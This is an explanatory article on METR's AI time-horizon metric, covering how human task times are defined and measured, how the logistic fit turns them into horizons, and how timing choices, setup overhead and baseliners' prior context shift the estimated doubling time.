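# What counts as the start and end of a task when measuring AI time horizons

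## How human working time becomes an AI time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours has roughly an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the metric in March 2025 and updates a public chart of it as new models appear.

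Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the metric because AI models were reaching top scores on ordinary benchmarks faster and faster. Scores on different tests share no unit, so nobody had a good way to compare GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with the models of 2025. Human working time provides a common unit for tasks that take three seconds and tasks that take eight hours, and readers can understand it without knowing the tests. But the resulting figure depends on when METR started and stopped timing people, what those people already knew, and whose attempts METR counted.

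### What the hours refer to

METR gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the metric's authors, opens with the question of what such a figure means. The hours measure a person's working time, not how long the model can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent (an AI model together with the software that gives it tools and lets it take many steps) is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. Agents often write in one go code that a person would build up by trial and error, and they look up fewer things. An agent can also run for days and still fail at a task that takes a person ten minutes.

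The time horizon also does not measure the share of a job that AI can automate. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the group expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The people it times also lack the background knowledge that an employee brings to familiar work. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score. An AI with an eight-hour horizon may therefore be unable to do an ordinary employee's day of work.

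A 50% success rate could mean that the agent always succeeds on half of the tasks of that length, or that it succeeds half the time on each of them. METR found something in between for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt on about a third, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

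### The calculation

METR first pays skilled people to do a task and times them. It then excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in 4 hours and the other in 9, the geometric mean is √(4 × 9) = 6 hours, slightly less than the ordinary average of 6.5. In a geometric mean, someone who takes twice as long as usual exactly offsets someone who takes half as long. METR uses the result, called the task time and written t, as the task's difficulty rating.

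Kwa and colleagues then ran each agent about eight times on the same task, and METR later settled on six runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure.

The last step joins the two sets of results with a curve. Kwa and colleagues took the idea from item response theory, a branch of the statistics of human testing in which a curve relates a test-taker's ability to the difficulty of a question. Item response theory infers the difficulty of a question from how the test-takers do on it. METR fixes the difficulty beforehand, from the human clock, and fits for each agent the curve

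p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task with task time t, and h and β are estimated by the fit. The time horizon is h. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is σ(0), or one half. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer.

A made-up case with two tasks shows the arithmetic. Two people finish the first task in 20 and 80 minutes, which gives t = 40 minutes. The second is the 6-hour task from above, so t = 360 minutes. An agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs on the short task (75%) and in 2 of 8 on the long one (25%). Since σ(x) equals 75% when x is log 3, and 25% when x is −log 3, the curve must satisfy two equations:

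β(log h − log 40) = log 3

β(log h − log 360) = −log 3

Subtracting the second from the first gives β log 9 = 2 log 3, so β = 1. Then log h = log 40 + log 3, and h = 120 minutes. The agent has a time horizon of two hours, although neither task was two hours long. The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. An 80% chance of success requires x = log 4, so the 80% horizon is 120 / 4 = 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. With more than a hundred tasks, no curve passes through every point, so METR uses the best fit and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.

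Suppose METR had timed the tasks differently and every task time had come out 50% longer. The two tasks would then have ratings of 60 and 540 minutes, and the same algebra would give h = 180 minutes. The agent's time horizon would grow from two hours to three, even though every run ended as before. The same holds for any constant factor c. Multiplying every t by c adds log c to every log t, and adding log c to log h cancels the change, so the curve with horizon c × h fits exactly as well as the old one did. A timing rule that multiplies every task time by the same factor therefore multiplies every agent's horizon by that factor and does not change the growth rate. A rule that lengthens short and long tasks by different proportions can change the growth rate.

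Results from METR's data largely match the algebra. The standard calculation treats t as precisely known, though it is often estimated from only a handful of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for error in t. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time (the calendar time it takes for the best models' horizon to double) changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

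The formula also assumes that multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 should then add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to the assumed straight line elsewhere. A small gain in ability can therefore move a model's horizon across that range and look like a large improvement. Frontier models passed that range some time ago, so the problem affects earlier points on the chart more than recent ones.

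### The tasks and the people

The original task suite, meaning the set of tasks from which METR calculates horizons, had 170 tasks, nearly all from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds) |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files (56 minutes) |
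| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) | 7 | 8 hours | Make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing what it does |

Kwa and colleagues wrote the short SWAA tasks to measure models from before 2023, which could do almost nothing that took longer. They judge that a task of about an hour begins to resemble a job someone might pay for on its own, and that an eight-hour task amounts to a valuable software project.

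How t is produced varies between sources. On an HCAST task with a graded score, the person works towards a target score and t is the time they take to reach it. An agent must reach the same target to succeed. RE-Bench instead fixes the time at eight hours for every task and derives the target score from human results, using the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR had no human timings for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so it used its researchers' estimates.

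METR calls the people it times baseliners. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. For the 2025 paper, they made more than 800 attempts at tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as they could. They were skilled but new to the particular project, and METR advises interpreting a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours.

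### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues used these tasks to measure 12 frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025. GPT-2 had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had the longest, at about 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons against release date gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled every 204 days. o3 lay above the long-run line, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, which both suggest that growth was accelerating.

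Models soon became too capable for the task suite to measure well. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, TH1.1, which gave a long-run doubling time of 196 days, the same as a refit of the old data. Two months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks, the human times for many of those were guessed rather than measured, and the model was close to solving everything in the suite. Under these conditions, small statistical choices can noticeably change the estimates. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty that restrains the fitted curve, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of older models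 fell by less. By May, the chart carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR extended the suite in an update published on 20 November by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than anything in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every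 3.6 months.

At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.4-fold at the earlier doubling time of 207 days. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated their trend to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the current pace, growing from a working week (40 hours) to a working month would take about seven and a half months. According to both press accounts, the original chart already showed a doubling every four months, which is closer to the 143 days for the 2024 models than to the paper's headline figure of seven months.

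Progress is uneven across kinds of work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America. A time horizon of one working week describes tasks whose results someone can check, and its accuracy depends on the human times used to calculate it.

### The choices inside t

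A value of t looks like a plain reading from a stopwatch. Before anyone can take that reading, though, someone has to settle:

- the unit of work, since a week of small repairs could be one long task or fifty short ones;
- the start, which may come before or after the person reads the instructions and gets the software running;
- what the person already knows, as a newcomer and the author of the code will need very different times for the same repair;
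- what to do with the hours of people who give up, run out of time or hand in something wrong;
- the finish, which could be the moment the work passes an automatic test or the moment a colleague would accept it;
- whether the clock starts again when a reviewer checks the work and sends it back for correction.

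## What counts as one task, and when its clock starts

Timing a task requires deciding where it ends and the next one begins. METR requires a task to be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Without such a rule, anyone could create a task of any length by joining short ones.

### One long task or many short ones

If a person solves a thousand maths problems in a row, each taking an hour, they have worked for a thousand hours, but METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand people could take one problem each and finish within the hour, and so could a thousand copies of an AI model.

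If the thousand problems counted as one task, an agent's measured horizon would depend almost entirely on the pass mark. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each problem. If passing required 450 correct answers, it would pass almost every time and get credit for a 1,000-hour task. If passing required all 1,000, its chance would be 0.5 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero. It would need to solve each problem 99.93% of the time to have a 50% chance of passing.

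METR treats a search for a few specific items in ten million words of text the same way. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 667 hours, or four working months, to read it all. A hundred people could each read a hundredth of the text in under seven hours, without knowing what the others had read. The work divides easily when the goal is to find every mention of a name, but not when it is to check whether a witness contradicts something they said 9,000 pages earlier, because the two statements may have gone to different readers.

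METR's example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A second engineer who joins after three hours has to catch up on that work before being much help. Adding people does little to shorten the task, so its length gives some indication of how much a worker has to keep track of.

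*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter the work of AI agents, similarly defines a task as long-horizon if its outcome materially depends on retaining information, keeping track of dependencies, or recovering from problems over repeated interactions. The number of steps is a poor measure of this. In the study's running example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside its own workspace. Repeated failures can also turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run may only mean the agent made many mistakes.

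Human hours avoid that problem because they don't depend on how the agent behaves, but they don't measure dependent steps alone either. David Rein told AXRP that one intuition behind the metric is the number of actions a task requires, though he conceded that this is hard to define. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation may both take a couple of minutes for people who know how, even though the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. AI models could already solve olympiad problems that very few people can, yet they often failed at everyday chores slightly harder than booking a flight, and METR wants to capture what they were missing.

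The task suite only partly achieves this. One of METR's longer tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for computing a short fingerprint of a file. Rein described it as requiring expertise more than a long series of actions. Much of the difficulty is knowing which published attack to adapt.

A single item of real work can also contain more than one task. Kwa and colleagues tested several models on issues (requests for a fix or a change) from one of METR's own code repositories, and found that one issue contained two separate pieces of work. The repository's maintainers had spent 235 minutes on one piece and 5 minutes on the other. After the researchers split the issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the long piece in all five runs and got full marks on the short piece in all five. If they hadn't split it, the issue would have counted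 as a four-hour task that the model never completed, and the data wouldn't have shown its success on the short piece.

### Projects that need colleagues

A project that takes a team several months is hard to classify. The team can divide the work, but not trivially. For example, the people building a database and the people building the website that uses it have to keep adjusting to each other's work.

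In a January 2026 note for METR, the 2025 paper's lead author, Thomas Kwa, described the time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. For one person working alone, serial labor and total labor are the same. If five people work full-time on a project for a month, the total labor is 835 hours, but the serial labor is 167 hours, the working time from start to finish. One person doing the whole project might need a different number of hours from either figure, since they would skip the meetings but have to learn four other people's jobs.

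METR's tasks don't show which number to use, because none of them involves back-and-forth with another person, whereas most human tasks that last months require collaboration. Kwa says a three-year horizon might mean that the AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the job with no feedback at all. Without any tasks of this kind, Kwa says, there is no right answer.

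The indivisibility rule therefore works well for tasks of hours or days but becomes awkward for tasks of months, because the longer a task is, the less often one person does all of it. A suite of month-long tasks that followed the rule strictly would consist of solo projects, such as writing a large program from a fixed specification. Such projects are a small and unusual part of the work that takes people months.

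### Working hours, calendar time and waiting

A month of work is about 167 hours, while a calendar month has about 730. Kwa and colleagues used 167 hours for their forecast of one-month AI because people can't work around the clock. The calendar figure is 4.4 times as large, or slightly more than two doublings. Anyone who reads "a one-month horizon" as 730 hours would therefore expect it more than 14 months too late at the original doubling time of 207 days, or nearly eight months too late at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. Likewise, the 16-hour limit above which METR called its measurements unreliable is two working days.

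Working hours can still include waiting. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for describing what AI agents can do, sorts tasks into five tiers by how long they would take a person, from less than a minute to more than a week. It counts only active time, not passive waiting. If someone starts a three-hour computation and waits for it to finish, only the few minutes spent launching it and checking the result count.

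RE-Bench, the source of METR's eight-hour machine learning tasks, instead limits elapsed time, and all eight hours count toward the task time. Some of these tasks involve training language models, and time spent waiting for a training run counts the same as time spent writing code. In one task, the person has to predict the best trade-off between a model's size and its number of training steps for a large computing budget, using only much smaller training runs.

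Suppose a task consists of one hour of work and a seven-hour training run. The task takes one hour if only active time counts and eight hours if waiting counts too. An agent with a one-hour horizon would have roughly even odds of completing it, and if waiting counts, each success would be recorded as one on an eight-hour task. If long tasks involve proportionally more waiting than short ones, as seems likely in machine learning, counting the waiting inflates long horizons more than short ones and makes progress look faster.

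But waiting can make a task harder. If a training run takes two hours, a person with eight hours can do four runs at most. They have to choose the experiments carefully, because one careless mistake wastes a quarter of their time. They may also plan the next step while they wait. Counting only the hours at the keyboard would miss both effects.

One way to test whether the time people take on a task reflects its difficulty is to check whether AI models fail more often on longer tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) ran this test on benchmarks from other fields. METR considered the relationship too weak for a meaningful time horizon if doubling the human time raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half of the models. The average on the original suite corresponds to an increase of about 82%. Nguyen and Fithian note in their reanalysis of METR's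 data that METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos. This may be because a person needs an hour to watch an hour-long video even if the question concerns ten seconds of it.

Elapsed time is also a poor measure of work for AI agents. *AgentTime* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at MATS and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, tests whether agents can work for a requested length of time, from about a minute to several days. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 typically missed the requested time by a factor of 2.9, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by a factor of 1.2. Even an agent that stopped on time had not necessarily worked on the task throughout.

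### The two timers

METR started the clock one way for tasks that take seconds and another way for tasks that take minutes or hours.

For HCAST tasks, outside contractors worked in Vivaria, the software platform METR also used to run the agents, while METR recorded their screens and audio. The clock covered the time they spent reading the task, finding their way around the environment, doing the work and submitting the result. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the usual setup adds seconds to tens of seconds of overhead, which is negligible for an hour-long task but would badly distort the measured time for a task that takes less than two seconds.

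The researchers therefore built a separate web app for the SWAA tasks and timed METR's own employees. The timer started after the person had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer, so the recorded time covers only reading and answering the question. People had one attempt at each multiple-choice question, to discourage guessing. On fill-in-the-blank questions, they could keep trying until they got the answer right or skipped the question.

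Each method makes sense for its own tasks. A SWAA task represents a single step in a longer piece of work, such as choosing which of four files to open, and a programmer in the middle of a project doesn't reread the project description before each step. An HCAST task represents a whole assignment, which begins with reading the instructions. But METR put both sets of times on the same scale and fitted one curve through them, even though the suite is consistent on this point only within each set. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that different conventions for human times could change the horizon by more than 1.25-fold, and that consistency mattered most.

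### What the recordings showed

Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of baseliners at work. On tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent 25% to 75% of the time, or roughly 1 to 11 minutes, reading instructions or working out how to submit the answer correctly. HCAST instructions usually run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, so reading them once would rarely take more than a couple of minutes. Where the share was high, people were probably rereading the instructions or struggling with the submission process.

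The researchers also found that baseliners spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one address to another). This is general professional knowledge that they had partly forgotten, and the time spent recalling it is separate from the time it takes to learn an unfamiliar codebase.

Recall and reading instructions affect the time horizon differently. If people spend about the same share of their time on recall whether a task takes ten minutes or ten hours, recall lengthens every task by about the same factor. If that share is exactly 25%, the factor is 1.33, and removing recall time would lower every agent's horizon by a quarter without changing the growth rate. Reading instructions takes roughly the same few minutes before a short task as before a long one, so it lengthens short tasks by a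 much larger factor.

Fifty recordings are a small part of the 558 attempts behind the HCAST and RE-Bench times, and the researchers call the survey small. The range of 25% to 75% also means that the overhead varies widely between tasks or people. The recordings are good evidence of a substantial overhead on short tasks, but nobody could use them to correct the time of any particular task.

### A fixed overhead shrinks the scale

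The effect is easiest to see with a simple model in which every task has the same overhead s. If the work itself takes w minutes, the clock shows

recorded time = w + s.

With an overhead of 5 minutes, a task with 5 minutes of work is recorded as 10 minutes, and a task with 480 minutes of work is recorded as 485. The long task contains 96 times as much work as the short one, but its recorded time is only 48.5 times as long. The gap between them shrinks from 6.6 doublings to 5.6.

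An AI model that improves from the short task to the long one therefore appears to have progressed by one doubling less than it actually did. If the amount of work that models can handle doubled every 180 days, they would need about 1,185 days to cover this range. The chart would show 5.6 doublings in that time, or one about every 212 days.

The distortion mostly affects short tasks. When w grows by 1%, the recorded time grows by only w / (w + s) percent, so the chart shows that fraction of the true growth at each point.

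| Work itself | Recorded time with a 5-minute overhead | Share of true growth that the chart shows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 75% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 5 minutes | 92% |
| 8 hours | 8 hours 5 minutes | 99% |
| 40 hours | 40 hours 5 minutes | 99.8% |

Five minutes of reading matter mainly for models from 2023 and 2024, whose horizons were between a few minutes and about half an hour. They make no difference for models that can do a week of work. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises with human time over much the same range. Kwa and colleagues report horizons of 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o and 39.2 minutes for o1, a 4.3-fold increase. Subtracting 5 minutes from each gives 4.2 and 34.2 minutes, an 8.2-fold increase. This is only a rough indication, because a proper correction would change the time of every task and fit the curves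 again. But it suggests that a few minutes of overhead could hide a doubling between two models released in the same year.

The five-minute overhead is an assumption, and it can't be right for every task. HCAST includes tasks with a recorded time of about one minute, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia, and their overhead must be less than that. Longer tasks probably have longer instructions and more files to look through. If overhead grew in proportion to the work, it would, like recall, not change the growth rate. The real overhead is presumably between a fixed amount and a fixed share of the work, so the simple model somewhat exaggerates the distortion.

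SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects, provides some evidence of what happens when the clock starts later. Its annotators estimated how long a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, so the estimates exclude those hours. Kwa and colleagues compared the estimates with the times of their own contractors, who had no such preparation. Four tasks labeled as taking under 15 minutes took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes, while the researchers had assigned the category a value of 3.9 minutes. Two tasks labeled as taking one to four hours took about 132 minutes on average, compared with an assigned value of 120.

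The contractors needed about 29 minutes more than the assigned time on the easy tasks and 12 minutes more on the harder ones. The easy tasks took more than eight times as long as assigned, and the harder ones took 1.1 times as long. This looks much more like a fixed amount of added time than a constant multiple of the assigned time, although the comparison covers only six tasks and some of the gap must come from bad estimates.

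Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew about 6-fold on METR's own tasks, from 6.4 to 39.2 minutes. On SWE-bench Verified, where the clock starts later, it grew about 62-fold, from 0.83 to 51.2 minutes. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was around 70 days, about half the 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues consider the underestimated times of the easy tasks a likely cause of the steeper trend, but the benchmarks also contain different tasks, so the clock may not account for the whole difference.

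### Where the two timers meet

In the cases so far, the overhead makes growth look slower. Across the boundary between SWAA and HCAST, it makes growth look faster, because tasks longer than about a minute include overhead and shorter ones include almost none.

Suppose a model improves from tasks with 10 seconds of work to tasks with 5 minutes of work, a 30-fold improvement. The SWAA timer records the short task as 10 seconds, but the ordinary setup adds 5 minutes of overhead and records the longer task as 10 minutes. The chart therefore shows a 60-fold improvement, which is one doubling too many.

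If models then go on to tasks with 480 minutes of work, the chart loses that doubling again. From 10 seconds to 8 hours, the work increases 2,880-fold and the recorded time 2,910-fold. The mismatch therefore hardly changes total growth over the full range, but it makes growth look too fast while models pass from seconds to minutes and too slow while they pass from minutes to hours. If progress did speed up after 2023, the mismatch would hide part of the acceleration.

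One comparison points in that direction. When Kwa and colleagues left out the SWAA tasks and looked only at models from 2023 to 2025, the doubling time fell from 207 to 172 days. That calculation uses only the longer tasks, so it doesn't cross the boundary between them and SWAA. But it also covers different years, and a real acceleration in AI progress would produce the same result even if the timing method had no effect. The researchers also regard the difference as within the margin of error.

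It is hard to learn more from the existing data because few tasks fall near the boundary. METR aimed for most SWAA tasks to take 2 to 15 seconds, while most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 95% of the SWAA tasks and 1% of the HCAST tasks. Its horizon must lie in the gap between them, but its exact position depends more on the shape of the fitted curve than on any task of that length. METR did not revisit this when it moved to TH1.1. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models and left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed significant changes to the software that lets models use tools.

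Kwa and colleagues point out that models' success rates drop abruptly at a task length of about one minute, between SWAA tasks and HCAST tasks. The timing method changes at the same point, so a mismatch between the two methods could explain the drop, but so could the change in the kind of task. A SWAA task needs a single answer, and on some of them a model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. An HCAST task usually requires an agent to use tools over many steps.

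The extra minutes on the clock would, by themselves, make the drop smaller. If a recorded minute on an HCAST task contains only 30 seconds of real work, models should do better on the task than its rating suggests. The change in the kind of task therefore probably explains most of the drop and masks any effect of the timers.

### Whether setup is part of the job

All this treats setup time as an error to remove, which is disputable because real assignments also begin with reading the instructions. A freelancer who spends ten minutes reading a client's brief will charge for that time, and METR wants its hours to match the hours such a person would need.

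AI agents also misread instructions. Kwa and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to find the tallest building in the world in 1972. GPT-4o failed because its code looked only at buildings completed in 1972, while the later model o1-preview included everything built up to that year. A setup correction would subtract the time spent reading instructions, which is the part of the task GPT-4o got wrong. Agents and people generally got the same instructions, so there is a case for timing people on the whole task, including the reading.

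The case against counting setup is strongest for the time people spend learning how to submit. METR's tasks need answers that a program can score, which restricts the form a solution can take. A programmer who fixes a bug for a colleague doesn't have to work out where a scoring program expects to find the answer. The time spent learning this comes from the test's format and probably has little to do with how hard the task is for an AI. It would also shrink with practice, so the same task could get a shorter time simply because the baseliner had already done other tasks on the platform.

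It therefore makes sense to start the clock when a person who already knows the platform begins to read the task. The measured time would then include understanding the assignment but not learning to use the testing software. A practice task before the first timed one would remove most of that learning with little extra effort. The existing times are harder to correct because the review of the recordings put reading and submitting into a single category. If that category took up half of a ten-minute task, the corrected time could be anywhere from five minutes, if it was all trouble with submission, to ten, if it was all reading.

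## What the person already knows before starting

Even with an agreed starting point, two equally good programmers can take very different amounts of time to make the same fix if one of them wrote the code. Kwa and colleagues call this extra knowledge "context", which they define as information that experienced employees use on a task but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. In their example, the maintainer of a software package may guess a bug's cause from past bugs and find the faulty lines quickly because they know the codebase. They may also know the organization's priorities, which helps them choose between a quick patch and a thorough fix.

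Professional knowledge, such as how port forwarding works, falls outside this definition because outside experts have it or can look it up. An example of context is the reason one company still forwards a port to a server from 2014, which only two employees may remember.

### Context and skill

METR's baseliners have less context than the average employee but probably more skill. Kwa and colleagues point out that junior engineers often need weeks at a company before they contribute anything of economic value. Someone who starts without that context will therefore take longer than an employee in the middle of a project. But the researchers think their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the times. The baseliners are less skilled than the very best engineers, though, and METR (2026) notes that employees of AI labs, for example, would be faster.

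METR limits the effect of context by choosing tasks that need little of it. METR still thinks its task times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs have much more context.

Kwa and colleagues checked the effect of skill using data they already had. For tasks that at least two people had completed, they recalculated the results using only the fastest time, and again using only the slowest. They describe their findings as largely robust to changes of this kind. Testing the effect of context required a separate experiment, because the contractors they had timed were all outsiders.

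### Five issues from METR's own code

For that experiment, the researchers chose five recent issues from one of METR's internal repositories, which the models couldn't have seen in training. They split one issue that contained two separate pieces of work, which made six. Unlike SWE-bench Verified, the experiment didn't require that a program could check the solutions. The researchers recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to fix each issue, then gave issues to outside contractors and to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1.

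The maintainers graded the results as if they were reviewing pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone has to approve before they enter the shared code. They used four grades:

- 1 for a change they could merge as it was;
- 0.75 for a change with small blemishes that they could still merge;
- 0.25 for a change that needed minor corrections before merging;
- 0 for a change that was wrong and needed fundamental rework.

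The table shows the times and grades. The models' grades are averages over 5 to 12 runs.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor (grade) | Slowdown | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 16.2× | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 5.7× | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 min | none | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (1) | 13.8× | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
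| 10 | 20 min | none | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 18.6× | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. In issue 8, for example, the whole request apart from its title reads: "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." A maintainer knows which function this refers to and what the weights should be, but someone new to the code first has to spend time finding out what the runs are, where the code resamples them and why anyone would want to weight them. The work the contractor submitted after 113 minutes still needed corrections before the maintainers would merge it, so the real slowdown on this issue was larger than the table shows.

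Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten Python files. The maintainers needed less than five minutes and considered it the easiest of all the issues, but the contractor took over an hour and a half. None of the roughly 30 model runs succeeded. GPT-4o averaged 0.02 because it scored 0.25 on one of its 12 attempts and zero on the rest.

The slowdown varies more than threefold between issues, but the extra time varies much less. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers. On the three five-minute issues, they took about 16 times as long, and at that rate the 20-minute issue would have taken them more than five hours. It took them less than two, though their solution was unfinished. The contractors seem to have needed a little over an hour to find their way around the code regardless of the issue, but this comparison depends on the single 20-minute issue.

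The study has only four pairs of times, and two of the four contractor solutions got less than full marks. On the second part of issue 9, the contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task. The differences in time also can't be fully attributed to context rather than skill, because METR hired its maintainers through its own selection process and they might be faster than the contractors on any code.

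Kwa and colleagues also timed the grading, which took maintainers an average of 3.5 minutes per solution and the contractors who tried it 8 minutes. This 2.3-fold difference suggests that insider knowledge saves a smaller share of the time when judging a fix than when writing one. The contractors also graded less consistently, with correlations of 50% to 60% between graders, compared with 88% to 91% for maintainers. The researchers timed grading because an agent is only worth using if its cost plus the cost of checking its work is less than the cost of a maintainer's time for the fix.

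### Why contractor time predicted the models better

The three models' horizons on METR's ordinary tasks were 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o, 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39.2 for o1. If maintainer time were the right measure of difficulty, all three should usually have managed the five-minute issues. With β = 1, METR's curve simplifies to

p = h / (h + t),

which gives a rough prediction for the four issues with both a maintainer time and a contractor time.

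| Model | Predicted success from maintainer times | Predicted success from contractor times | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 25% | 0.36 |
| o1 | 83% | 31% | 0.43 |

An average grade isn't quite a success rate, because it includes partial marks. Real agents' curves also don't all have β = 1. Even so, the maintainer times are too optimistic by a factor of about two to six, while the contractor times come much closer. Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing the models' results with their success rates on other tasks of similar length. They suggest that the time horizon corresponds better to the work of a low-context person than of a high-context one.

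One reason is that the models, like the contractors, got the issue and the code but none of the conversations and earlier work that the maintainers remembered. The other is that METR computes a model's horizon from the times of people who are new to each task, so the horizon is not directly comparable with a maintainer's five minutes.

Still, contractors and models struggled with different things. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools and methods, and asked questions like "what is DVC?" (a program for managing data and processing steps) or "what is bootstrapping again?" (a statistical method based on resampling). The models consistently knew such things but got lost in the larger codebase. A contractor might spend half an hour reading about DVC, which lengthens the task time but doesn't make the task harder for a model that already knows DVC.

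Contractor time may therefore have predicted these models' results partly by luck. It includes time contractors spent because they lacked knowledge the models had, and it doesn't directly measure the models' difficulty with large codebases. If a later model handled large codebases much better, contractor time would stay the same and might no longer predict the model's results.

### An engineer with a few hours' head start

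The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified fall between a newcomer's and a maintainer's times because the annotators imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Leaving those hours out of the estimates affects the measured horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones, which can explain much of why the doubling time is 70 days on this benchmark but 143 days on METR's own tasks.

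A weak model solves mostly easy tasks, so its horizon depends on the times assigned to those tasks, which were far shorter than the contractors' times. A strong model's horizon depends more on the longer tasks, where the assigned times were close to the contractors' times. The short times assigned to easy tasks therefore lower the start of the trend and leave its end roughly in place, which makes the line steeper.

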